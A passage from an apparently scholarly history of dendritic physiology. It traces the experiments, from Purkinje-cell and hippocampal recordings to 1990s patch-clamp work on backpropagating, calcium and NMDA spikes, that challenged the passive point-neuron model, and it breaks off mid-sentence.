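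The best intracellular evidence of this period came from Alden Spencer and Eric Kandel, who recorded from hippocampal neurons in 1961. They found that a small, abrupt rise in voltage often came just before a full action potential, and called it a fast prepotential. In their recordings, reproduced in the handbook chapter *The Physiology of Supraspinal Neurons in Mammals*, fast prepotentials from different spikes match exactly when superimposed, but the slow rises that precede them do not. When Spencer and Kandel injected a weak current to lower the cell's voltage, some fast prepotentials appeared without a full spike.

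A small event that always has the same shape looks like an all-or-none spike that started elsewhere and shrank on its way to the electrode. Spencer and Kandel proposed that the spike started in a patch of excitable membrane in a dendrite, with less excitable membrane between such patches. In the caption to their diagram, they described the location of this trigger zone as "conjectural". Recording only from the soma, they could not rule out every other source, such as a spike in a neighbouring cell connected by an electrical junction.

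### Electrodes inside Purkinje cell dendrites

The dispute between Llinás and his critics concerned Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. Each cell's dendrites form a dense, flat tree that reaches almost to the surface of the brain. Thin axons called parallel fibres run through these trees and excite them, so an experimenter can activate the outer dendrites by stimulating the surface.

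The fluid outside cells becomes slightly negative where positive ions flow into them. In most vertebrates, stimulating the surface produces a late negative wave that turns positive about 100 µm down. In alligators and pigeons, the wave stays negative deeper than this, and in pigeons it also arrives later at those depths. Llinás and his colleagues took this pattern to mean that spikes were travelling down the dendrites towards the soma.

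After Calvin and Hellerstein replied that a passive cable could cause similar delays, Robert Zucker compared the calculations behind the two positions. According to Bower, Zucker concluded that neither side's standard model could settle the dispute. He thought Rall and Gordon Shepherd's newer model of cells in the olfactory bulb probably supported Llinás's position. Calvin objected that Zucker's model had too many free parameters and defended his own as the simplest that could explain the delays.

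In 1971 Llinás and Charles Nicholson published recordings from sharp electrodes inside the dendrites of alligator Purkinje cells. Very weak stimulation of the parallel fibres produced a small all-or-none spike. Stronger stimulation produced three small steps followed by a large depolarisation, and still stronger stimulation merged the steps into a single, sharply rising action potential. Injecting current through the electrode also produced responses in the dendrite.

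A passive dendrite would have responded more smoothly as the stimulus grew. Llinás and Nicholson concluded that several separate patches of membrane were firing. In their scheme, a spike in one patch weakens as it spreads through the passive membrane between patches, but is still strong enough to fire the next one. The signal reaches the soma in a series of jumps and does not spread into neighbouring branches. Inhibition acts mostly on the branches that receive it. Such a cell would resemble the two-branch neuron that no single threshold unit can imitate, but its branches would generate their own spikes.

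Llinás and Hess (1976), in *Tetrodotoxin-resistant dendritic spikes in avian Purkinje cells*, then investigated which ions carry these spikes. In anaesthetised pigeons, they bathed the surface of the cerebellum in tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks most voltage-dependent sodium channels. They also applied 3-aminopyridine, which reduces the potassium currents that shorten spikes. After about 15 minutes, stimulation no longer produced field potentials, so the parallel fibres and the cells' axons had stopped firing.

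Sharp electrodes 150 to 300 µm below the surface still recorded spikes in the dendrites. These were smaller than normal and lasted up to 40 milliseconds, compared with about 10 before the drugs. They disappeared when Llinás and Hess applied manganese or cobalt, which block calcium channels. In control experiments, these metals had little effect on spikes in the parallel fibres or in the Purkinje cells' axons and somas. The dendritic spikes therefore depended on calcium, and since nothing else was firing, they could not have spread from the soma.

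### Sodium and calcium spikes in mammals

Thin slices of living brain tissue made such experiments much easier, because a slice does not move with the animal's pulse and breathing. In *Intradendritic recordings from hippocampal neurons*, Wong, Prince and Basbaum (1979) recorded from dendrites in slices of guinea pig hippocampus, in areas CA1 and CA3, and confirmed under the microscope that the electrode had been in a dendrite.

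The dendrites typically fired bursts of two kinds of spike. Fast spikes had a low threshold and disappeared in tetrodotoxin, so they depended on sodium channels. Slow spikes had a higher threshold and persisted in the drug. Injecting current into a dendrite could set off a burst, but injecting it into the soma of a CA1 cell did not. In two cases, Wong and his colleagues recorded at the same time from what they presumed to be the soma and a dendrite of the same CA3 cell. A burst at either site seemed to set off a burst at the other.

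The fast spikes might still have spread from the soma. In *Electrophysiology of isolated hippocampal pyramidal dendrites*, Benardo, Masukawa and Prince (1982) cut CA1 dendrites off from their somas, so that spikes in them could not have come from the soma, and compared these spikes with those of intact dendrites. But the cut also stops current from draining into the soma as it normally would, so the experiment does not show where spikes begin in a whole cell.

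The most influential recordings came from Llinás and Mutsuyuki Sugimori, who published two papers in 1980 on Purkinje cells in brain slices from guinea pigs. Hounsgaard and Häusser reprinted the paper on dendrites, with their own commentaries, in *Probing the functional properties of mammalian dendrites* (2012). Llinás and Sugimori used special microscope optics to see individual dendrites, so they knew where the electrode was. They injected current at different distances from the soma and found three main kinds of response.

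| | Fast spike | Slow spike burst | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ion | Sodium | Calcium | Calcium |
| Largest in | Soma | Outer dendrites | Outer dendrites |
| Size in the dendrites | Almost nothing in the outer third | 30 to 60 mV | 10 to 30 mV |
| With tetrodotoxin | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| With cadmium, a calcium-channel blocker | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |

The plateaus could last for hundreds of milliseconds. A rise of about 10 mV in the dendrite was often enough to start a slow burst, whereas the soma needed about 20 mV. The fast spikes faded with distance from the soma as if spreading passively. Purkinje cells thus differ from the hippocampal cells, whose dendrites also showed sodium spikes.

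Llinás and Sugimori considered whether the electrode had damaged the dendrites and so kept the fast spikes from entering. They thought this unlikely because field recordings from living animals, which do not require piercing the cell, had shown the same failure. Stimulating the dendrite directly also did not produce a larger fast spike. They concluded that the dendrites lacked the necessary sodium channels.

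Their results also complicated Rall's theory. Calcium plateaus greatly lower a dendrite's resistance, so how far a signal can travel depends on the dendrite's recent activity.

Llinás and Sugimori could not record from the whole tree of one cell, so their map combines measurements from several cells. Häusser notes that later research changed some details. For example, the spontaneous firing and the plateaus turned out to depend mainly on sodium channels in the axon, and calcium channels are not confined to the dendrites. He still credits the paper with showing convincingly that outer dendrites can generate spikes independently of the soma.

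It was much less clear how often dendrites do this in a working brain. In Purkinje cells, natural input from the climbing fibre, an axon that excites the cell very powerfully, could set off dendritic spikes. But Llinás and Sugimori could not use the parallel fibres to stimulate small parts of the dendritic tree, and their slices lacked the usual inhibition from neighbouring cells. In the hippocampus, Wong and colleagues found that even synaptic input strong enough to fire the cell did not normally cause dendritic bursts. They concluded that this possible amplifier was "not ordinarily functional".

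### Why the passive picture survived

Researchers who took part in this work have described several reasons why active dendrites were slow to gain acceptance. Häusser writes that most neuroscientists underestimated dendrites for many years because dendrites were so inaccessible, and that a lack of good recordings left many questions open. Even when someone recorded a spike in a dendrite, it was often unclear where the spike had started. Jørn Hounsgaard adds that, before 1980, dendritic spikes seemed to be curiosities of sharks, alligators and birds. Llinás and Sugimori began their paper by saying that the dendrites of many central neurons appeared to be passive, and claimed only that some neurons were different.

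Recording only at the soma probably made dendrites look more passive than they were. From the soma, an experimenter would have seen little of the calcium spikes in Purkinje cells and could not have triggered the bursts in CA1 cells by injecting current.

Moving the sharp electrode to a dendrite created another problem, because current leaks out through the hole the electrode makes. If the hole adds a leak of 10 nS, the response to a steady injected current falls by about 17% in a thick dendrite with a resistance of 21 million ohms, the average in Llinás and Sugimori's recordings. In a thin branch of 300 million ohms, it falls by 75%, which could easily prevent a spike. Llinás and Sugimori report that their stable recordings generally came from thick dendrites. The thin branches, which make up most of the tree, remained largely unexplored.

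Passive theory was also convenient, because modellers could solve its equations with only a few measurements. Voltage-dependent channels make the resistance change with the voltage, so the cable equation is no longer linear and modellers usually have to simulate the tree step by step. They also need to know the number and behaviour of the channels in each part of the tree, which nobody had measured in detail. This convenience probably helped to preserve the passive picture. That is an inference, but the history of Purkinje cell models supports it.

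Bower describes an early model by András Pellionisz and János Szentágothai that had active branches. It divided the dendritic tree into four branches, each of which added up its inputs and fired when the sum reached a threshold. The soma then added up the branches' spikes. Pellionisz and Llinás later built a much more detailed model with 62 compartments but put no voltage-dependent channels in the dendrites, although Llinás had argued for years that the dendrites were active. A later model by Shelton, based on the measured shape of a real cell, also had passive dendrites. Shelton called this an assumption and hoped that others would add more complex properties.

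Hounsgaard thinks that the slice recordings soon ended the view that dendrites are passive, but Goaillard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "mostly passive" dendrites still dominate the usual view of the neuron. The two accounts may describe different groups, since specialists could accept active dendrites while others kept using a simpler picture. Specialists also still had open questions in 1991, when Turner and colleagues wrote that several groups had recorded sodium spikes in hippocampal dendrites but that nobody had yet determined where those spikes began.

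## The dendritic recordings of the 1990s

To find out where a spike begins, an experimenter has to record from at least two places on the same cell at once. This was very difficult with sharp electrodes, and Wong and his colleagues managed it in only two cases in 1979. In the early 1990s, Bert Sakmann's laboratory in Heidelberg found a way to see living dendrites in a brain slice and attach electrodes to them. The recordings that followed partly supported both sides. Spikes in cortical cells usually begin near the soma, as the traditional view held, but they travel back through active dendrites, and the dendrites can also start spikes of their own.

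### Two electrodes on one cell

Brain tissue scatters visible light, so an ordinary microscope shows little below the surface of a slice. Infrared light scatters less. In 1993 Greg Stuart, Hans-Ulrich Dodt and Sakmann described a microscope that combined infrared light with differential interference contrast, an optical method that brings out the edges of transparent objects. A video camera showed the image on a screen, so experimenters could watch a dendrite about 1 µm thick while they steered an electrode towards it.

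Stuart and Spruston (1995), in *Probing dendritic function with patch pipettes*, describe how to record from a dendrite. The electrode is a patch pipette, a glass tube with a fine, smooth tip. The experimenter gently blows fluid out of the tip while moving it through the slice. When the tip touches the dendrite, the experimenter stops blowing and applies slight suction, and the membrane seals against the glass. The pipette then records only the currents through the small patch of membrane under its tip. A short pulse of suction breaks the patch, and the pipette can then measure the voltage inside the dendrite and inject current.

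The seal largely solves the leakage problem. Its resistance is more than 5 billion ohms, so its leak conductance is less than 0.2 nS. This reduces the response of even a thin branch with a resistance of 300 million ohms by less than 6%.

Patch pipettes have drawbacks too. Once the patch is broken, the pipette solution mixes with the fluid in the cell and can wash out substances that the channels need. The pipette also adds capacitance to the dendrite. Experimenters can check for both effects by leaving the patch unbroken, since a passing spike still produces a small current across it.

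An experimenter with one electrode on a dendrite and another on the soma can tell which way a spike is travelling by which electrode detects it first. A spike travelling outward at 0.24 metres per second, a speed measured in hippocampal dendrites, reaches an electrode 240 µm along the dendrite one millisecond after it reaches the soma. To tell whether the spike began in the soma or the axon, the experimenter also needs to record from the axon.

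### Spikes that start near the axon and travel back

Stuart and Sakmann published the method's first important result in 1994. They recorded from pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the rat's cortex, the fifth of six layers counted from the surface. Ramaswamy and Markram (2015), in *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, describe a cell with a roughly triangular soma and two sets of dendrites. Basal dendrites spread out from the bottom of the soma. A single thick apical dendrite rises from the top, gives off side branches, and ends in a tuft of thin branches in layer 1.

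Evidence on these cells conflicted at the time. In 1993 Wade Regehr and his colleagues concluded from measurements of current that synapses far from the soma could start spikes in the dendrites. Stuart and Sakmann tested this more directly, with electrodes on the soma and either the apical dendrite or the axon of the same cell. Piochon, Kruskal and colleagues (2013) recount in *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* that Stuart and Sakmann excited the cells by injecting current into the soma, injecting it into the dendrite, and stimulating synapses. In each case the action potential started in the axon, near the soma.

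The spike also travelled backward from the axon into the dendrites. Neuroscientists call this a backpropagating action potential. Stuart and Sakmann found sodium channels in patches of dendritic membrane, which renew the spike as it spreads.

Dendrites were clearly not passive, but the final step that makes the cell fire still took place near the axon, as the traditional view held. In 1995 Sakmann and his colleagues even cited the 1994 paper among the sources for the "prevailing view" that synaptic potentials spread passively to the soma, add up there and trigger a spike in the axon. A modeller could therefore cite the same evidence to justify giving a neuron one threshold in one place.

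*A model of spike initiation in neocortical pyramidal neurons* (1995) offered an explanation for why dendrites with sodium channels do not start the spike, even when an experimenter injects the current there. Its computer model had realistic numbers of sodium channels in the soma and dendrites, but many more in the axon initial segment. Wherever the simulated current entered, the spike began in the initial segment and then spread into the dendrites.

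Later measurements support this explanation. Goaillard and colleagues report that the membrane where the spike begins, 35 to 45 µm from the soma, has a sodium conductance of 2,500 to 3,000 picosiemens per square micrometre (pS/µm²). Stuart and Sakmann had measured about 40 pS/µm² in the dendrites. The spike also begins far enough along the axon that the soma, with its large area of membrane, draws off less of the current.

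Backpropagation is relevant to the 1943 assumption that a neuron's response does not depend on its previous activity. A spike that travels into the dendrites changes the voltage at the cell's own synapses, so an input arriving a few milliseconds later acts on a dendrite in a different state. Stuart and Sakmann's experiment did not show whether this affects when the cell fires next, but experiments on the same type of cell soon did.

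### How far a spike gets

Spruston, Schiller and colleagues (1995), in *Activity-Dependent Action Potential Invasion and Calcium Influx into Hippocampal CA1 Dendrites*, repeated the experiment in the hippocampus, where claims of dendritic spikes went back to 1955. They used slices from rats that were mostly 28 days old and recorded up to 390 µm from the soma. When the stimulus was just strong enough to fire the cell, the spike always appeared first at the soma. When the stimulus was several times stronger, the spike started in the nearby dendrites in a few cases. They thought this might explain some of the earlier reports, including Andersen's, but did not know whether such strong, synchronised input normally occurs in a living brain.

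Spruston and colleagues also tested whether the dendrites actively help the spike travel. They blocked the sodium channels with tetrodotoxin and used an electrode to reproduce a previously recorded action potential in the soma. In all four tests, this artificial spike was much smaller when it reached the dendrite than a real spike at the same place.

A single spike shrank somewhat as it traveled from the soma into the dendrites. In a series of 10 to 20 spikes in one second, the later ones shrank much more in the dendrites but hardly at all at the soma. More than 300 µm from the soma, the decline was usually abrupt. In 9 of 11 recordings there, more than half of it happened between two consecutive spikes. Full recovery took a few seconds.

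An abrupt decline suggests that the spike stops at a particular place. To find that place, Spruston and colleagues filled cells with a dye that shows calcium entering the dendrites. In 14 of 17 cells, the spikes late in a series appeared to fail somewhere along the apical dendrite. They searched for the exact location in 11 of these cells, and in 7 it coincided with a major branch point. A spike is more likely to fail there because its current has to charge two branches at once. In 3 of the 5 cells where they could see both branches, the spikes entered one branch better than the other.

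Two synapses at the same distance from the soma can therefore receive different signals, depending on which branch they are on and how recently the cell has fired. This is hard to reconcile with McCulloch and Pitts's assumption that neither position nor previous activity matters. But this finding concerns what happens in the dendrites after a spike, and does not by itself show that the cell's output changes.

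Other types of neuron behave differently. In 1995 Michael Häusser, Stuart, Claudia Racca and Sakmann recorded from dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra, in the rat midbrain. Spikes in these neurons also begin in the axon, but they travel through the dendrites almost without shrinking. In Purkinje cells, Stuart and Häusser found that sodium spikes spread only passively, as Llinás and Sugimori had concluded in 1980. Goaillard and colleagues give sodium conductances that fit these differences, although the value for dopamine neurons comes from a later study.

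| Type of neuron | Sodium conductance of the dendrites | A spike in the dendrites |
|---|---|---|
| Purkinje cell | 20 pS/µm² or less | Fades passively |
| Layer 5 pyramidal cell | About 40 pS/µm² | Travels actively but shrinks |
| Dopamine neuron | About 75 pS/µm² | Hardly shrinks |

The shape of the dendritic tree also affects how much the spike weakens. Each branch point weakens it, and a Purkinje cell has a very large number of them, while a dopamine neuron has few.

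The dopamine neuron also differs from the cell that McCulloch and Pitts described, in which synapses sit on the soma and the axon leads away from it. The axon of a dopamine neuron usually grows out of a dendrite, up to 200 µm from the soma. A synapse on that dendrite may therefore be closer to where spikes begin than a synapse on the soma. Even a modeller who wants to assign weights by distance would be wrong to measure from the soma in such a cell.

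### Channels that boost and channels that dampen

Backpropagating spikes are large enough to open voltage-dependent channels almost anywhere. An ordinary excitatory input is much smaller, and if it opened no channels, the dendrites might still be effectively passive for incoming signals. Jeffrey Magee and Daniel Johnston examined this in CA1 cells in 1995. They sealed pipettes against the dendrites without breaking the membrane, so they could observe individual channels while the cell responded to its synapses. Stuart and Spruston report that in these recordings, even excitatory inputs too weak to fire the cell opened sodium and calcium channels.

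McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a fixed number of active synapses fires a neuron. If input at one synapse opens channels that boost input at the next, the number needed depends on which synapses are active together. Stuart and Spruston cautioned that nobody yet knew how much these channels boosted the inputs. They proposed injecting an artificial synaptic current into the dendrite, measuring the result at the soma, and repeating this with the channels blocked.

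Two years later, Dax Hoffman, Magee, Costa Colbert and Johnston showed that the same dendrites also contain a high density of A-type potassium channels, which open quickly when the voltage rises and let positive charge out of the cell. The density increases with distance from the soma. These channels reduce excitatory inputs, limit how far action potentials travel back into the dendrite, and make it harder for a spike to start there.

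A dendrite with sodium, calcium and potassium channels is active, but if their boosting and dampening effects roughly cancel, its inputs may still add up almost as they would in the point neuron's weighted sum. To refute the weighted sum, experimenters therefore have to show that the combined response to several inputs differs from the sum of the responses to each input alone.

The balance of channels varies by cell type. *Voltage-gated K+ channels in layer 5 neocortical pyramidal neurones from young rats* (2000) reports that potassium currents get smaller with distance along the apical dendrite of layer 5 cells. With fewer potassium channels to oppose a rise in voltage, spikes would start more easily in the outer part of the dendrite.

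### Calcium spikes near the tuft

Jackie Schiller, Yitzhak Schiller, Stuart and Sakmann studied that outer part next, in *Calcium action potentials restricted to distal apical dendrites* (1997). They recorded from layer 5 cells of four-week-old rats, with one electrode on the soma and another 540 to 940 µm away, near or in the tuft. Stimulating synapses there could produce a spike that depended on calcium channels and stayed in the outer dendrite, even when the soma remained below its threshold.

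This finding complicates the first assumption of the 1943 model, that a neuron either fires or does not, because one part of the cell can fire while the rest stays silent. The axon's output is still all-or-none, so the assumption holds for the signals that other neurons receive. But a single all-or-none variable cannot represent the state of the whole cell.

A companion study by Stuart, Schiller and Sakmann (1997), *Action potential initiation and propagation in rat neocortical pyramidal neurons*, clarified the conflicting results of 1993 and 1994. They stimulated synapses at different distances from the soma and recorded up to 700 µm from it. Stimulation in layer 4, fairly close to the soma, produced a spike at the soma first. Stimulation further up, in layer 2/3, could produce a regenerative event in the dendrite before the action potential at the soma, but the action potential still started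 in the axon. Regehr's group was right that distant synapses can set off spikes in the dendrites, but these spikes act as a strong input to the axon, whose threshold still determines whether the cell fires.

### One spike and one weak input make a burst

Dendritic input alone must be strong to trigger a calcium spike near the tuft. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, found that a backpropagating action potential makes the spike much easier to trigger. They worked with slices from rats aged 28 to 58 days and placed up to three electrodes on each layer 5 cell. They injected a current shaped like a synaptic input through the outermost electrode, on average 693 µm from the soma, and used another electrode to make the soma fire.

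In one cell, the outer electrode was 770 µm from the soma. Larkum and colleagues obtained the following results.

| Current injected | Calcium spike in the dendrite? | Output of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 nanoamperes (nA) in the outer dendrite | No | No spike |
| Enough at the soma to reach threshold | No | One spike |
| Both, with the dendritic current 5 milliseconds later | Yes | A burst of spikes |
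| 1.2 nA in the outer dendrite | Yes | A burst of spikes |

The sequence of events in the combined case is as follows.

1. The current at the soma fires the axon once.
2. The action potential travels back up the apical dendrite, becoming smaller and wider, and raises the voltage near the tuft. This is not enough to cause a calcium spike.
3. The weak current near the tuft arrives while the voltage there is still raised, and the two together cross the dendrite's threshold.
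4. A calcium spike starts in the outer dendrite. It lasts longer than an ordinary action potential and sends a large current down towards the soma.
5. This current fires the axon again, once or twice more, in quick succession.

Larkum and colleagues tried the combination in 27 cells, and all of them responded this way, firing an average of 2.2 spikes at about 100 per second. The dendritic current needed was about half that required to trigger a calcium spike without the backpropagating action potential. Larkum and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten synapses might supply this smaller current.

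The burst depended on the delay between the two injections. In one cell, with the current set just at threshold, a delay of 7 milliseconds produced a burst, and delays of 3 and 11 milliseconds did not. Across eight cells, the threshold was lowest at a delay of 5 milliseconds. At delays of 10 to 130 milliseconds, it was slightly higher than if the cell had not fired. A spike therefore makes the outer dendrite more excitable for a few milliseconds and then less excitable for about a tenth of a second, which contradicts the assumption that previous activity does not matter.

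The result also contradicts the assumption that an input's position doesn't matter. The 0.3 nA input had shrunk to 1.4 mV by the time it reached the soma. A point neuron whose threshold is 20 mV above rest would need about 14 inputs of this size to fire, and adding one of them after a spike would make almost no difference. In the real cell, that one input turned a single spike into a burst. This effect depended on the input arriving at the outer dendrite, where it could combine with the returning spike before shrinking on its way to the soma.

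Larkum and colleagues then tested the effect of inhibition. In five experiments, they recorded from an inhibitory neuron and a pyramidal cell it contacted. The inhibitory input was tiny (in one pair, it lowered the voltage by 0.75 mV in the dendrite and 0.2 mV at the soma), but it abolished the calcium spike and the rest of the burst every time, leaving the first action potential intact. Changing the dendrite's voltage through an electrode just beforehand did not do this, so Larkum and colleagues suggested that the inhibition worked by shunting. When they stimulated many inhibitory fibres together, the block could last up to 400 milliseconds.

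McCulloch and Pitts assumed that one active inhibitory synapse prevents a neuron from firing. Here the neuron still fired, and inhibition removed only the extra spikes from one part of the dendritic tree. A single negative weight cannot describe this effect either, because the same inhibitory input has almost no effect on the first spike and eliminates the next two.

Most of these experiments used electrodes in place of synaptic input. When Larkum and colleagues stimulated fibres in layer 1, a backpropagating spike helped to trigger a full calcium spike in only three of ten cells. In the other seven, the calcium spike was small or absent. They then gave three cells low doses of drugs that weaken inhibition, and fibre stimulation combined with a backpropagating spike triggered a full calcium spike every time. This fits their finding that inhibition controls the mechanism, but it also means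 that the result depends on a balance of excitation and inhibition that a slice may not reproduce.

Larkum, Kaiser and Sakmann (1999), in *Calcium electrogenesis in distal apical dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal cells*, report that a rapid series of backpropagating action potentials above a critical frequency also triggers dendritic calcium spikes, even without separate input to the tuft.

### NMDA spikes in thin branches

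The apical dendrite is thick enough for a patch pipette, but most of a pyramidal cell's synapses are on much thinner branches. Many of these branches produce a kind of spike that depends on receptors at the synapses.

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release glutamate, which acts on two main types of receptor, AMPA and NMDA. Stuart and Spruston applied one-millisecond pulses of glutamate to a patch of membrane from a hippocampal dendrite, first at +60 mV and then at −60 mV. The AMPA receptors passed current at both voltages. The NMDA receptors passed it freely at +60 mV, but at −60 mV, near a neuron's resting voltage, magnesium ions kept blocking them.

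An NMDA receptor therefore passes much current only when glutamate is present and the voltage is raised. When several neighbouring synapses are active, their AMPA receptors raise the local voltage, which drives out some of the magnesium. Current then flows through the NMDA receptors and raises the voltage further, which unblocks more of them. Above a certain level of input, the process sustains itself and becomes a spike. Scattered synapses may release just as much glutamate without raising the voltage far enough at any one spot.

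In *NMDA spikes in basal dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons* (2000), Schiller, Major and colleagues reported these spikes in layer 5 cells of the rat. They activated clusters of neighbouring inputs, recorded the voltage at the soma and used calcium-sensitive dye to see which part of the dendrite responded. The calcium signal was large but stayed within the activated stretch of dendrite. At the soma, the spike raised the voltage by 5.9 mV on average and increased the response to the inputs by 226%. The rise lasted about 64 milliseconds, measured at half its height.

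The effect of a synapse on a basal dendrite depends on whether its neighbours are active. This contradicts the point-neuron model's assumption that a synapse's position does not matter, and no fixed weight can account for it. Neighbouring inputs on these dendrites produce a larger response than the sum of their separate responses, whereas in Rall's passive branches they produced a smaller one.

After an NMDA spike, the soma also stays closer to its threshold for more than 50 milliseconds, over 200 times the quarter of a millisecond that McCulloch and Pitts allowed for combining impulses.

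A single NMDA spike still has only a modest effect on the cell as a whole. If the threshold is 20 to 30 mV above rest, it would take about four to six rises of 5.9 mV to reach it, assuming they simply add up. Manita and colleagues note that a single NMDA spike causes at most one action potential, whereas several together can set off a calcium spike and a burst. *Synaptic integration in tuft dendrites of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (2009) later found NMDA spikes in the thin branches of the tuft as well, including branches that could not start a calcium spike.

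### Spikes that tell synapses when the cell fired

Learning can work as Hebb proposed only if a signal that the postsynaptic cell has fired reaches the synapse, which may be hundreds of micrometres from that cell's axon. A backpropagating action potential is an obvious candidate for this signal.

Two papers in *Science* tested this idea in 1997, and Piochon and colleagues summarise both. Magee and Johnston paired weak synaptic inputs with backpropagating spikes in CA1 cells. The pairing caused long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the synapses, but neither event did so alone. When they applied tetrodotoxin to the dendrite to stop the spikes from reaching the synapses, the pairing no longer caused potentiation. The cell continued to fire, so the effect depended on the spike arriving in the dendrite.

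Henry Markram, Joachim Lübke, Michael Frotscher and Sakmann studied the timing by recording from two connected layer 5 cells at once and controlling when each fired. The synapse grew stronger when its input came 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell's spike, and weaker when the input came 10 milliseconds after. At 100 milliseconds, neither order had a lasting effect. Neuroscientists now call this effect of timing spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

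Modellers often describe it with two exponential curves:

change in w = A e^(−Δt/τ) if the input comes first

change in w = −A e^(−Δt/τ) if the spike comes first

Here Δt is the interval between the two events, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades. This τ is separate from the membrane time constant, and A can differ between the two lines. If τ is 20 milliseconds, an interval of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the largest change, and an interval of 100 milliseconds gives less than 1%.

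Unlike the simple version of Hebb's rule, this one can lower a weight. It strengthens an input that could have helped to cause the spike and weakens one that came too late. Calcium probably explains at least part of the difference. Piochon and colleagues report that more calcium enters when the input comes first, and that strengthening seems to require more calcium than weakening.

These results contradict the 1943 assumption that the structure of a net never changes, though McCulloch and Pitts had never believed it. Markram and his colleagues showed that the order of spikes matters over intervals of a few milliseconds, and they identified a physical signal that could convey that order.

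A backpropagating spike carries less information than most artificial networks need for training. It signals to a synapse that the cell has fired, which is the y in Hebb's rule and in Rosenblatt's. Rosenblatt's rule also needs the correct output, t, which the cell's own spike cannot supply.

A modeller can apply the two equations for spike-timing-dependent plasticity to an integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no dendrites, because they refer only to the times of spikes. A synapse's location matters if the backpropagating spike reaches some synapses and not others, and the evidence on this varies. Schiller, Helmchen and Sakmann (1995), in *Spatial profile of dendritic calcium transients evoked by action potentials*, found that backpropagating spikes let calcium into every part of a layer 5 cell's dendritic tree, including the tuft. In the hippocampus, Spruston and colleagues saw later spikes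 fail at branch points. They pointed out that synapses on different branches might then change differently even if they received the same input.

Some researchers doubt that backpropagating spikes are the usual trigger. Piochon and colleagues describe experiments in which synapses grew stronger without any sodium spikes, and others in which local dendritic spikes worked better than backpropagating ones. Local spikes last longer, so they may let in more calcium. These results fit a model in which each branch controls its own synapses. That would depart further from the point neuron than Markram's timing rule does. But the two explanations are compatible, because a backpropagating spike can help start a local one.

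The rule also differs between cell types. In Purkinje cells, where sodium spikes hardly enter the dendrites, learning depends on calcium spikes that the climbing fibre sets off. A parallel-fibre input that arrives shortly before such a spike generally weakens, the opposite of what happens in the cortex.

### From the slice to the living brain

Nearly all these experiments used slices, which show what dendrites can do when an experimenter chooses the input. A slice receives no signals from the eyes or whiskers, and cutting it removes many of the axons that would normally contact the cell. Experimenters instead injected current or used electrical shocks that activated many fibres together. Neither method shows how often natural inputs arrive close enough together in space and time to start a dendritic spike.

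In *Interpreting in vivo calcium signals from neuronal cell bodies, axons, and dendrites*, Ali and Kwan (2019) name background activity, chemicals that modify how neurons respond, and inhibition as reasons why dendritic signals in a living animal may not match those in a slice. The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Background activity makes the membrane leakier, which weakens signals, as Rall's theory implies, but it also raises the voltage, which brings dendrites closer to their thresholds. Inhibition could suppress the coincidence mechanism most of the time or restrict it to particular moments.

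The age of the animals is another limitation. Ramaswamy and Markram describe large changes in the tuft of layer 5 cells during a rat's first six weeks. At two weeks, spikes there depend mainly on sodium. At four weeks they depend more on calcium, but they are still fairly small and often don't make the soma fire. By six weeks they often do. Most of the 1997 recordings came from rats about four weeks old, while the 1999 recordings included animals up to eight weeks old. Age may be part of why calcium spikes seemed confined to the dendrite in the earlier study and caused bursts in the later one.

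Results from layer 5 may not apply to other cells either. The modelling paper *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration* cites evidence that pyramidal cells with shorter apical dendrites have weaker calcium spikes, which cause only one action potential. Layer 5 cells are among the largest in the cortex. Their size made them easy to patch and may have made their dendrites look more independent than those of most cells.

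By the end of the decade, researchers had begun to image dendrites in living rats with microscopes that could reach deep into the cortex. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* (1999) reports calcium spikes in deep-layer cells, but *Spread of dendritic excitation in layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons* (1999) describes action potentials that faded quickly with distance from the soma.

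## Whether the point neuron still predicts what real neurons do

By the end of the 1990s, physiologists knew that dendrites can generate spikes, but not how much these spikes change a neuron's output in a living brain. Disagreement about this has lasted partly because people confuse three questions. The first is what a neuron can compute when an experimenter or programmer chooses its inputs. The second is what it computes with the inputs it naturally receives. A neuron might be able to compute exclusive-or, for instance, but never receive inputs that make it do so. The third is whether a network needs neurons with such abilities or could do the same work with a larger number of simple units.

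The evidence also comes from both recordings and simulations. A recording shows what a real cell did, but usually at only a few places. In a simulation, researchers can examine every synapse and branch, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions about the cell.

### What a neuron can be made to compute

In 1983 Christof Koch, Tomaso Poggio and Vincent Torre simulated a cat's retinal ganglion cell, one of the cells that send signals from the eye to the brain, with passive dendrites. They found that shunting inhibition could veto an excitatory input if the inhibition was at the same spot or on the path from there to the soma, and that it left inputs on other branches largely intact.

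The effect follows from the formula for a synapse's local voltage. With an inhibitory conductance gᵢ at the same spot, the formula becomes

V = E × g / (g + gᵢ + G)

In the thin branch from the section on passive dendrites, where E is 65 mV and G is 3.3 nS, an excitatory synapse of 1 nS raises the voltage by 15 mV. Inhibition of 50 nS cuts this to about 1.2 mV. Koch and his colleagues found that strong, precisely located vetoes needed roughly that much inhibition, which is a demanding condition. They concluded that a passive tree with inhibition that strong could perform hundreds of separate operations on its inputs.

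Passive branches can also detect whether inputs are spread out, because neighbouring inputs have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. As *Cellular computation and cognition* explains, a cell with two branches may stay silent when several inputs arrive on one branch, but fire when the same number are split between both.

Active branches can instead favour inputs that are close together. Alon Polsky, Bartlett Mel and Jackie Schiller tested this in slices of rat cortex for their 2004 paper *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*. They stimulated synapses at two places on a cell's thin dendrites, separately and then together, and compared the joint response with the sum of the separate ones. According to Ramaswamy and Markram's summary, inputs close together on one branch summed sigmoidally, while inputs far apart or on different branches summed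 linearly. In a sigmoidal sum, weak inputs add linearly, stronger ones set off a local spike and produce more than their sum, and further input adds little.

*NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* reports a similar pattern in a brain area that processes smells. Inputs to the same apical dendrite interacted strongly even when they were some distance apart, while inputs to different dendrites interacted much less.

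These recordings fit a model in which each branch is a unit of its own:
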